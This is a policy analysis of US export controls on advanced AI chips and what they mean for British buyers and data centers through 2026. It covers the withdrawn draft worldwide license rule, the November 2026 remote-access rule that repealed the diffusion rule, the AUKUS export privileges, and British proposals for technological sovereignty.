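### The draft worldwide license of early 2026

While the Technology Prosperity Deal was in trouble, the Commerce Department was working on a rule that would have directly affected British chip buyers. On 26 February 2026 a government website listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review by other agencies. A week later Reuters and Bloomberg reported its contents. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a rule requiring American permission for virtually all AI chip exports to any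 country.

The department never published the draft, so its terms are known only from these reports. It did confirm on X that it was debating new rules, which it said would not resemble the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" diffusion rule. Officials were instead discussing how to formalize the approach taken in the Gulf agreements.

The draft would also have covered allies. Alper and Nellis wrote that it was the first attempt to regulate chip exports to American allies since the administration dropped the diffusion rule, and that it departed from the Biden administration's premise that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions. They did not name Britain or mention any exemption for it. The table applies the terms they described to a British buyer and compares them with the Tier 1 terms.

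| Size of order | Draft of early 2026 | Tier 1 under the AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer accepts software that stops them from being linked into a cluster | Certificate and shipment notices |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the British government | As above, and the exporter sends BIS the certificate from about 16,000 H100s |
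| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export control officials as well | As above |
| 200,000 or more | British investment in American data centers, or security guarantees | As above |

The draft's lowest threshold was close to the diffusion rule's limit for small orders from its middle group of countries. For Nvidia's B200, that limit was about 750 chips a year. A British start-up buying a few hundred chips under the draft would have been in a similar position to a Brazilian one under the diffusion rule, except that it would have needed a license to link its chips together. The diffusion rule let small buyers link their chips, which is necessary to train a sizable model.

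The draft would have required assurances between governments for larger British projects such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, with more than 5,000 chips, and the planned data center at Loughton, with about 23,000. Nothing announced in Britain came near 200,000 chips, so the requirement to invest in the United States would not have applied at first. But the largest AI companies were already planning sites of that size elsewhere, and Britain would have had to meet the requirement to host one.

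The British government could probably have given assurances about smuggling without much difficulty. The greater danger was that Washington would ask for something unrelated to smuggling. In December it had suspended a research agreement to get concessions on food standards and digital regulation, and a licensing system would have let it apply much more pressure. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help stop diversion to China, but told Reuters that its global scope raised concerns about its use as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

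Khan's worry is plausible but unproven, and the draft's conditions are mixed evidence for it. Monitoring, site visits and limits on clustering have an obvious security purpose, but investment in American data centers does nothing to keep a chip in Britain out of Chinese hands.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after its listing. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found no explanation on the website. An American official told Reuters that the rule had only ever been a draft and that all the discussions were preliminary. A former official said the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. Freifeld's Reuters report, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026), also quoted people who knew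 the draft as saying that it seemed quite burdensome, which was the department's own complaint about the Biden rule.

Three days later, on 16 March, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration, which runs the program, promotes American exports but does not license them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the program ran in parallel with the BIS draft and was not its successor. This seems right, because the program could help an American company sell chips and models to a British customer, but BIS still decided whether the shipment needed a license.

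## November 2026: the formal repeal and Britain's position under the new rule

On 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect and removed the AI diffusion rule from the Export Administration Regulations. The new rule's main aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't freely buy, and BIS listed the repeal last in its summary. Ordinary British buyers are now roughly where they were in 2024, but British cloud companies with Chinese customers face a new restriction, and so do British companies that build data centers in Southeast Asia or Brazil.

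BIS again issued an interim final rule without consulting the public first. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). More unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

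Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November 2026 rule are the same AI chips as before, with the same classification numbers.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS wrote that the AI diffusion rule "has never been enforced". That accurately describes what BIS did, but the rule was binding law for 18 months, as GAO had pointed out in May. The repeal changed the law only from 19 November onward, so exporters could still legally face penalties for earlier shipments. The US government would probably find it hard to impose them after stating in the Federal Register that it had never enforced the rule.

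Morrison Foerster reported that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including several license exceptions and the entry for model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, gives a more detailed list. By that account, BIS:

- deleted Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, which contained the list of Britain and the other partners
- abolished License Exception AIA and marked its section "reserved", meaning that the number stays in the regulations with no text
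- abolished the small-order exception, LPP
- removed the validated end user program for data centers
- removed the controls on model weights, including the foreign direct product rule that covered models trained abroad

Gayed recommends Nvidia's shares in the same article, which is a reason to discount the newsletter's praise for the repeal. But the list of deletions is specific and fits what BIS and Morrison Foerster wrote. The partner list would also have had no purpose once BIS removed the provisions that used it.

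The end of the model weights control removes a future problem for British AI laboratories, which can now send the weights of a very large closed model to a customer in India without considering that control.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. One is License Exception ACM, for companies that develop, produce or store chips. British companies have little need for it at home, where no license requirement applies to them, but it could help a British designer whose chips pass through packaging plants in Malaysia.

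The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It still covers chips "destined to any location worldwide", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. An H100 in a Manchester data center is therefore subject to the EAR however it got there. It needed no license to arrive, but American law applies to what its owner does with it later. Without this wording, the new control on remote access would have missed many chips that British data centers receive directly from Asia.

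### Free to buy, without a named status

The license requirement for advanced chips again depends on a list of destinations. Morrison Foerster describes the list as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which were covered before the diffusion rule, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Britain is not on the list. A British-owned company can therefore bring any number of H100s to Britain for ordinary commercial use without a license, and it no longer has to sign the certificate that AIA required.

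British subsidiaries of Gulf or Singaporean companies can do the same, because the remaining headquarters test applies only to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS restated in the new rule that those companies and their subsidiaries need a license for advanced chips, so a Chinese-owned company in London still can't buy them without one.

No provision restricts British companies from buying chips, and the same is true of companies in Poland and Switzerland, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle group. Britain is still in country group A:5, but it doesn't need to be in that group to get chips.

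The table compares the three sets of rules for transactions that affect British companies. The middle column shows the diffusion rule, which BIS wrote but never enforced.

| Transaction | 2024 | AI diffusion rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British-owned company buys 5,000 H100s for Britain | No license | No license, but a certificate and shipment notices | No license |
| Emirati-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Britain | No license | License or validated status for most of the order | No license |
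| Chinese-owned company buys H100s for Britain | License | License | License |
| British company sells used H100s to a Swiss-owned firm in Britain | No license | Permission from BIS | No license |
| British cloud company rents 1,000 H100s in Britain to a Chinese company to train an ordinary chatbot | No license | No license | License |
| British-owned company buys 500 H100s for Malaysia | No license | No license, under the small-order exception | License |
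| British-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Malaysia | No license | License or validated status for most of the order | License |
| American-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Malaysia | No license | License or validated status for most of the order | No license, but the exporter reports to BIS |

The first and last columns match for purchases in Britain. They differ in the rows on renting to Chinese companies and on building in Malaysia, and in both cases British companies are worse off than in 2024.

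### Renting chips in Britain to Chinese companies

American export law had previously placed almost no limits on cloud computing. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's May 2025 guidance narrowed that position only for models meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

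Wiley notes that BIS still does not treat renting computing power as an export in itself. BIS attached the new license requirement to the chips instead, in section 744.24 of the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The requirement applies to data centers "wherever located", including those in Britain. CyberScoop instead described it as covering data centers in embargoed countries, which would have excluded Britain.

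The requirement starts above 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B200s, the limit is about 330 chips. That is small for AI training. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used as its threshold for controlled models. The control covers both training and running models, and it includes the weaker chips in category 3A090.b as well as the most powerful ones.

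It is less clear how an operator should count. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in one of these places, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Suppose a British data center rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. None exceeds the limit alone, but together they use 900 chips. A cautious operator would add them up, since the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP. TPP measures a chip's speed, not how long a customer uses it, so a week's rental appears to count the same as a year's.

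Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily help. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. A British company with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in London and another 400 in Manchester would exceed the limit if the two sites worked this way:

800 × 15,800 = 12.64 million TPP

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest.

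The control continues after delivery, which is its most far-reaching feature for British companies. A data center might buy its chips for British customers and sign up a large Chinese one two years later. That change of use can require the owner or operator to obtain an American license, even though no chip has moved. The same duty applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A British manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own servers, because the EAR's usual *de minimis* exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

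Operators have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the D:5 countries or Macau. Indirect access counts too, so renting to a reseller in Dubai that serves a company in Shenzhen could require a license. If Cyprus is still in D:5, a London software company with a Cypriot parent counts as a restricted customer.

Two points favor operators. BIS will consider license applications case by case, whereas since 2023 it had presumed denial when a Chinese-owned company wanted to acquire the chips. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media services use to choose what each user sees. A Chinese-owned video app could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Britain to select videos, but would need a license to train a chatbot on them.

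Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license, which Gayed calculates as a deadline of 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which for a data center could mean losing access to new American chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. A British operator with a large Chinese customer therefore has to consider its possible liability for past supply as well as the new deadline, and applying for a license would disclose that supply to BIS.

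The new control puts no special limit on renting to Indian or Brazilian firms, unlike the promises that AIA would have required. For Chinese firms, it applies at a scale that many commercial customers could reach.

### The exemption for American companies

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Department had been concerned about Malaysia and Thailand since at least May 2025. CyberScoop mentioned reports about Megaspeed, a Chinese company with $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

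Companies need a license to bring advanced chips into these countries, unless the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Exporters must report these exempt shipments to BIS. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first was due on 1 December 2026. Companies from Britain and other allies have no similar exemption.

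This puts a British company in Malaysia at a disadvantage to an American competitor. In 2024 neither needed a license there, and the diffusion rule would have restricted both on similar terms. Now the British company needs a license for even a single H100, while Oracle, which had planned a Malaysian expansion far beyond the diffusion rule's limits, doesn't need one.

The difference would matter most when companies compete for the same customer. If a bank in Singapore wants a new AI cluster, an American cloud provider can order the chips immediately, while a British provider has to wait for BIS. Gayed, who welcomes the rule on free-market grounds, presents this as an advantage for American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets.

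There may be a security reason for the exemption, since American prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle more easily than one in Jakarta, but that does not explain why BIS treated British companies like Indonesian ones. BIS could have extended the exemption to companies from A:5 countries, or from a shorter list of allies, and kept the reporting.

The exemption, as BIS summarizes it, may still let British groups qualify through a subsidiary headquartered in the United States. AIA required both the buyer and its parent to qualify, but the new exemption covers companies headquartered in the United States "or" those with an American parent. Read literally, it would cover a British group's subsidiary that had its headquarters in Texas and received the chips in Malaysia. A British group would want BIS to confirm that reading before relying on it, because export officials look for headquarters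 that exist mainly on paper.

The exemption also helps American-owned companies that operate from Britain. A London cloud company whose ultimate parent is American can send chips to its site in Singapore without a license, while a British-owned competitor in London needs one.

British operators have also lost options in the Gulf. If Gayed's list of deletions is right, a British company can no longer use the small-order exception or validated status for a data center in Saudi Arabia, so it has to apply for a license even for a small installation there.

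The new rule also affects some chip designers. If a designer is in a place where AI chips require a license, BIS now gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that its chips are meant for data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer or of its parent's headquarters can determine whether this restriction applies. A British-owned company designing chips in Cambridge should keep all the existing ways to overcome the presumption, but its design office in Singapore might not.

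Goods already on their way when the rule took effect can be delivered under the old terms for 30 days if they meet certain conditions.

### How BIS could extend the restrictions to Britain

The commerce secretary can add any country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. In the summary, BIS gives the same reason for the whole list, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

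Nothing suggests that anyone in Washington is considering adding Britain. If the secretary did add it, British-owned companies would need a license to install chips at home. The effect on American companies in Britain is uncertain, because BIS describes the exemption as applying to "these five countries" and does not mention later additions. If the exemption did cover later additions, Microsoft, for example, could install about 23,000 chips at the planned data center in Loughton without a license if it owned them, but Nscale would have to apply for one.

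BIS also warned governments directly. The Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it listed possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime"
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

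These are steps the department may take, and most would need a further decision. They could still matter to Britain. BIS did not define "status" in the summary, but the obvious meaning is a country's place in the country groups. Those groups affect many goods besides AI chips, so if Britain were downgraded, its companies could lose license exceptions for unrelated equipment. Import restrictions would go further and hurt British exporters that have nothing to do with chips.

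BIS did not explain what tolerating evasion means either. A government that knew of illegal rentals and ignored them would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a government that had no system for checking who rents computing power in its country would qualify too. The British government now has a reason to find out how much of the country's data center capacity serves Chinese companies, since the whole country could be penalized for one operator's behavior.

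### Reactions and the comment period

Singapore, one of the five countries, said it was reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The British government seems to have made no public statement by early December. As with the diffusion rule, most British buyers had little reason to complain, but this time British cloud companies with business in Southeast Asia did have reason to.

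American lawyers focused on what the rule would require of data centers. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had expected some of the changes, but that others were a surprise and would have major implications for many companies. It advised clients to consider raising their concerns with BIS, particularly about the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up computing power across sites.

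The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. British companies can comment on the same terms as American ones. Those with data centers in Malaysia or Singapore have an obvious reason to ask BIS to extend the American exemption to companies headquartered in allied countries.

Congress may also take a closer interest in chip controls. Morrison Foerster described the rule as coming amid concern about chips reaching China and "predictions of intense congressional oversight" of the administration's response. If Congress wrote chip controls into statute, BIS could not repeal them by regulation the way it repealed the diffusion rule.

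## How long American chip privileges last: Britain's case compared with others

Britain's Tier 1 status lasted four months before BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, and 22 months before BIS deleted it from the regulations. The export privileges that BIS gave Britain and Australia in April 2024, under the same act and by the same kind of rule, have lasted longer and survived the change of president. The legal form of a privilege therefore doesn't determine how long it lasts, although it does affect how easily Washington can take the privilege away.

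### Why BIS can reverse a privilege quickly

Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Both safeguards come from the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted BIS's export controls from them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, apart from some penalty cases. The 2018 act requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain the reasons, but the committees do not have to agree.

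BIS has used this freedom to loosen controls as well as to tighten them. It cited the exemption when it removed license requirements for Britain in 2024. It stopped enforcing the diffusion rule with even less procedure, issuing only a press release and an instruction to its own officials.

British buyers would notice a reversal quickly. BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license application in 2023, according to *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an explainer from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. A license requirement for Britain could therefore add more than a month to an order even if BIS approved every application, and the extra applications would probably lengthen the queue.

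### Who could challenge a change

A British company could appeal a license refusal by the Bureau of Industry and Security to the bureau itself, under Part 756 of its regulations. A company can use this procedure to challenge a decision in an individual case, but not to overturn a new regulation.

In court, the company would have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Either is much harder to show than that a decision was unreasonable. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to win.

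The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects some cases to reach the courts. Its *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) created a procedure for giving judges classified evidence without the other side present. A British company could therefore lose a case because of evidence it never saw.

In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, issued a notice that treated trade measures as a "foreign affairs function", which would exempt them from the Administrative Procedure Act. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice removing trade from APA review ultimately subject to court review* (2025) thought judges would decide for themselves whether the classification was correct. A former official expected little immediate effect on export controls, which the 2018 act already exempted.

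In an American court, the British government would face the same obstacles as a company. It could also complain to the World Trade Organization, as China did in December 2022 about the first chip controls, but the United States maintains that the organization cannot judge national security measures. In practice Britain would have to rely on diplomacy, comments to BIS, and allies in Congress, which can change the law.

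### The AUKUS export rule of April 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published its AUKUS rule on 19 April 2024, and it took effect the same day. It removed license requirements for a wide range of sensitive goods going to Britain and Australia:

- most of the military equipment that BIS controls, as opposed to the weapons controlled by the State Department
- missile technology
- many satellite-related items
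- technology for the hottest parts of jet engines

BIS had been issuing more than 1,800 licenses a year for such shipments to Australia and the UK. *Export controls eased on some goods to Australia and UK*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts their value at over $7.5 billion a year, or about $4 million per license. BIS kept its license requirements for firearms, some encryption products and devices for intercepting communications.

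The rule gave Britain and Australia nearly the same treatment as Canada, which had long been the most favored destination. BIS justified this partly by the steps both governments had taken to protect technology, including Britain's National Security Act 2023, which had strengthened protections against leaks of defense information. BIS also noted that both countries belonged to all four main international export control bodies.

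The AUKUS partners had agreed to cooperate on advanced AI, among other areas, but the AUKUS rule gave Britain no lasting protection for AI chips. It removed every national security and regional stability control that applied to Britain through the Commerce Country Chart, the table exporters use to look up license requirements by destination. Nine months later, BIS based the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement on regional stability too, but put it outside the chart, so the AUKUS rule did not block it.

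The AUKUS rule still appears to be in force. In the April 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*, each mark beside a country shows a type of control that applies to it. Britain, Canada and Australia each have two marks, while France and Poland each have five. The difference matches the three types of control that the AUKUS rule removed. The November 2026 rule amended ten parts of the regulations, but not Part 738, which contains the chart.

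### The defense exemption that Congress required

Weapons and other defense goods come under separate State Department regulations, and Britain's privilege there rests on an act of Congress. The defense authorization act that President Biden signed in December 2023 required the president to exempt most defense trade with Britain and Australia from licensing once he determined that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) points out that the act did not explicitly require BIS to make its own AUKUS changes.

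The State Department certified in August 2024 that Britain and Australia had comparable controls and had created matching exemptions for American companies. The American exemption began on 1 September. It covers trade among approved companies and government bodies inside the three countries. By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organizations had joined the list of approved users.

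The Trump administration kept and widened the exemption. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a final rule published on 30 December 2025, added a separate exemption for certain transfers that support the three countries' armed forces elsewhere in the world. The Pentagon had earlier announced a review of AUKUS, which raised concerns about American shipbuilding capacity, and Zhang (2025), in *Lawmakers exhort Trump*, reported that members of Congress were urging the president to keep the partnership.

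The State Department's answers to public comments show how the act constrained it. When companies asked it to extend the main exemption beyond the three countries' territory, it replied that Congress had set that limit. It also refused to drop certain notifications to Congress because the law required them. The act would also constrain an official who wanted to abolish the exemption, since it obliges the government to provide one.

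The department can still narrow it through its list of excluded technologies. A future administration could add items to that list without repealing anything. Over a trial period, about 18% of license requests for Britain and Australia involved items on the list, and the department processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days under a fast-track procedure that Congress also required.

The privilege that Washington would find hardest to withdraw does not cover AI chips such as the H100, because they are civilian goods under the Export Administration Regulations. It therefore does not protect British data centers.

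### The affiliates rule

BIS has also lifted restrictions for reasons unrelated to their merits. One was a rule, published on 30 September 2025, that extended the Entity List and some similar lists to companies at least 50% owned by companies on them. Under that rule, a British subsidiary of a listed Chinese company would have needed a license for the same goods as its parent, even if BIS had never named the subsidiary.

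The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS made that decision without considering the comments it had received on the original rule. If BIS takes no further action, the rule will come back into force.

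The notice gives no reason for the extension, but its timing suggests a link to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing, a connection DIGITIMES made in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). On 9 November, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. The ministry said this implemented what the two countries had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

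BIS suspended the affiliates rule properly, by publishing a Federal Register notice that changed the rule's legal effect. It could have done the same with the diffusion rule in May 2025. That would have spared exporters 18 months of doubt about a rule that was still legally binding.

### What lasted and what did not

The table compares these arrangements with Tier 1 and with the two bilateral arrangements that followed it.

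| Arrangement | Legal form | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS export rule | BIS regulation | April 2024, under Biden | In force |
| Defense exemption for Britain and Australia | Act of Congress and State Department regulation | September 2024, under Biden | In force, widened in December 2025 |
| Tier 1 status | BIS regulation | January 2025, under Biden | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
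| US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal | Non-binding memorandum | September 2025, under Trump | Suspended in December 2025, partly revived |
| Affiliates rule (a restriction) | BIS regulation | September 2025, under Trump | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates' place in country group A:5 | BIS regulation | July 2026, under Trump | In force, but approvals for two companies expire in April 2027 |

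Chip privileges are also at risk within a single presidency. The Trump administration suspended both the Technology Prosperity Deal and the affiliates rule within three months of creating them.

BIS issued both the AUKUS rule and the diffusion rule as regulations under Biden, but only the AUKUS rule survived, most likely because the two affected American companies differently. The AUKUS rule saved exporters about 1,800 license applications a year, so they had no reason to oppose it. The diffusion rule limited what Nvidia could sell and where Oracle could build, and both companies lobbied against it. Britain's Tier 1 status was part of the diffusion rule, so it ended when the rule was rescinded.

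### Are privileges granted by regulation fragile?

Several people in Britain argue that the country cannot rely on American technology, though they don't base the argument on Tier 1. The Commons science committee drew on recent American restrictions when it warned that access could vanish "at a whim", Times Higher Education reported. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concluded from restrictions on the AI company Anthropic that Britain cannot rely on its allies. *Locked in*, by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, makes a similar case. It reports that the US government has restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities.

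These examples concern AI models, which a company can withhold overnight, whereas chips already in a British data center keep working even if Washington stops further shipments. The restrictions on models were also neither permanent nor complete, since the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

The chip controls themselves are better evidence of instability. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it said it would approve the sales. The United States Studies Centre attributed the inconsistency to a conflict between security concerns and the commercial interests of American companies.

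Britain's current access seems safer than that, because it costs American exporters nothing and they would lose sales if it ended. In this it resembles the AUKUS rule more than the diffusion rule. But it has been tested by only one change of president, and the draft worldwide license of early 2026 shows that officials have considered restricting allies even at the expense of exporters. Washington could easily withdraw Britain's access under the law, but currently has little reason to.

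### Did Britain lose any access?

The rules also support a more reassuring interpretation, that Britain lost its rank above other countries but kept all its real access to chips. This is an inference from the regulations, and no official or researcher seems to have argued it publicly.

In the most common case, a British-owned company buying chips for use in Britain has not needed a license at any point since 2024, although the diffusion rule as written would have required a signed certificate.

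The November 2026 rule lowered Britain's rank, putting it level with Poland and Switzerland for purchases at home, but BIS had never enforced the higher rank. The AUKUS rule still puts Britain ahead of France and Germany for military and missile technology.

The inference fails for British companies with large Chinese customers or sites in Malaysia, because they face license requirements that did not exist in 2024. In Malaysia, they have also fallen behind their American competitors.

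Britain may also have lost some large data center projects that the caps on other countries would have diverted to it, though nobody knows how many.

### Has access become something to trade?

The United States Studies Centre argued in July 2025 that export controls were becoming entangled with trade negotiations. Its main example was a June 2025 agreement with China, in which the United States lifted restrictions on chip design software in exchange for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It also said Washington might impose strict controls on every country and then negotiate exemptions one by one. The draft rule of early 2026, which made Saif Khan worry about leverage over allies, came close to that.

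Events since then largely support this argument for China and the Gulf. The suspension of the affiliates rule coincided almost to the day with a Chinese concession. The United Arab Emirates received better access after promising enormous investments in the United States, although BIS also gave security reasons.

Britain is a weaker example because Washington has not so far made British chip purchases conditional on a trade concession. It did not restrict chip exports when it suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal, and the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule before it affected anyone.

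The United States has attached conditions to British access before. To receive the defense exemption, Britain had to show that its export controls were comparable to American ones and open its own defense trade to American companies. Those conditions concerned the same goods that the exemption covered. A demand that Britain abolish its digital services tax in return for chips would be different, because the tax has nothing to do with whether the chips are safe in Britain.

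### British proposals for reducing dependence

British politicians have responded mostly with plans for "sovereign" technology, meaning technology that Britain controls. IPPR defines sovereignty more loosely, as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on, and notes that governments are spending billions on it without being very clear about the goal. Most of the British proposals aim for independence from American companies, which is a separate goal from independence from American export law.

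The largest commitment came in June 2026, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support British AI start-ups. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) covered it together with £1.1 billion for the chip industry. That is less than 4% of the £31 billion that technology companies had promised to invest in Britain alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* reported that experts saw the plan as moving from abstract policy to practical questions of national control.

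British-designed chips could make the country less dependent on Nvidia, but the foreign direct product rule would almost certainly cover the most powerful ones, as it does nearly all advanced chips. Ordinary British buyers would need no license for them today, but BIS could require one, as it could for an H100.

Buying American chips early would give more immediate protection, because a later ban on shipments would not remove machines that are already running. The protection would be incomplete, because the November 2026 rule regulates what data centers do with chips they already have, and chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear.

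In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the government's computer systems depend on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. It called this a weakness that adversaries could exploit and argued for "truly sovereign alternatives". A British-owned cloud company would be less exposed to American cloud companies' decisions, but it would still need American chips. It could be more exposed to export controls than Microsoft if BIS added Britain to its list of five countries and kept the exemption for American companies.

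Other MPs want the government to measure the problem first. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026) describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make ministers publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure. The assessment could identify which services would suffer first if chip shipments stopped, but it would not reduce Britain's exposure to American law. Saran wants the government to go further by fixing the funding of start-ups and building a fuller range of technology at home. That could take many years, and any of that technology that used advanced chips would be subject to the same foreign direct product rule.

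The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (November 2026) proposes sorting trade with China into red, amber and green zones. It puts "sovereign and allied capabilities" in the red zone and urges the government to define what Britain must control. The report is about dependence on China, and counting allied capabilities as secure would leave Britain reliant on American chips. The proposal could still help indirectly, because Washington has threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, and Britain could more easily rebut that charge if it watched Chinese involvement in its technology industry more closely.

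Unlike these proposals, an American statute could limit what BIS can do. Congress could follow the model of the defense exemption and require BIS to let British companies buy AI chips without a license as long as Britain kept comparable export controls. In return, Britain would probably have to police resale and the renting of computing power more strictly. Congress would also have to pass the statute at a time when many members want tighter chip controls.
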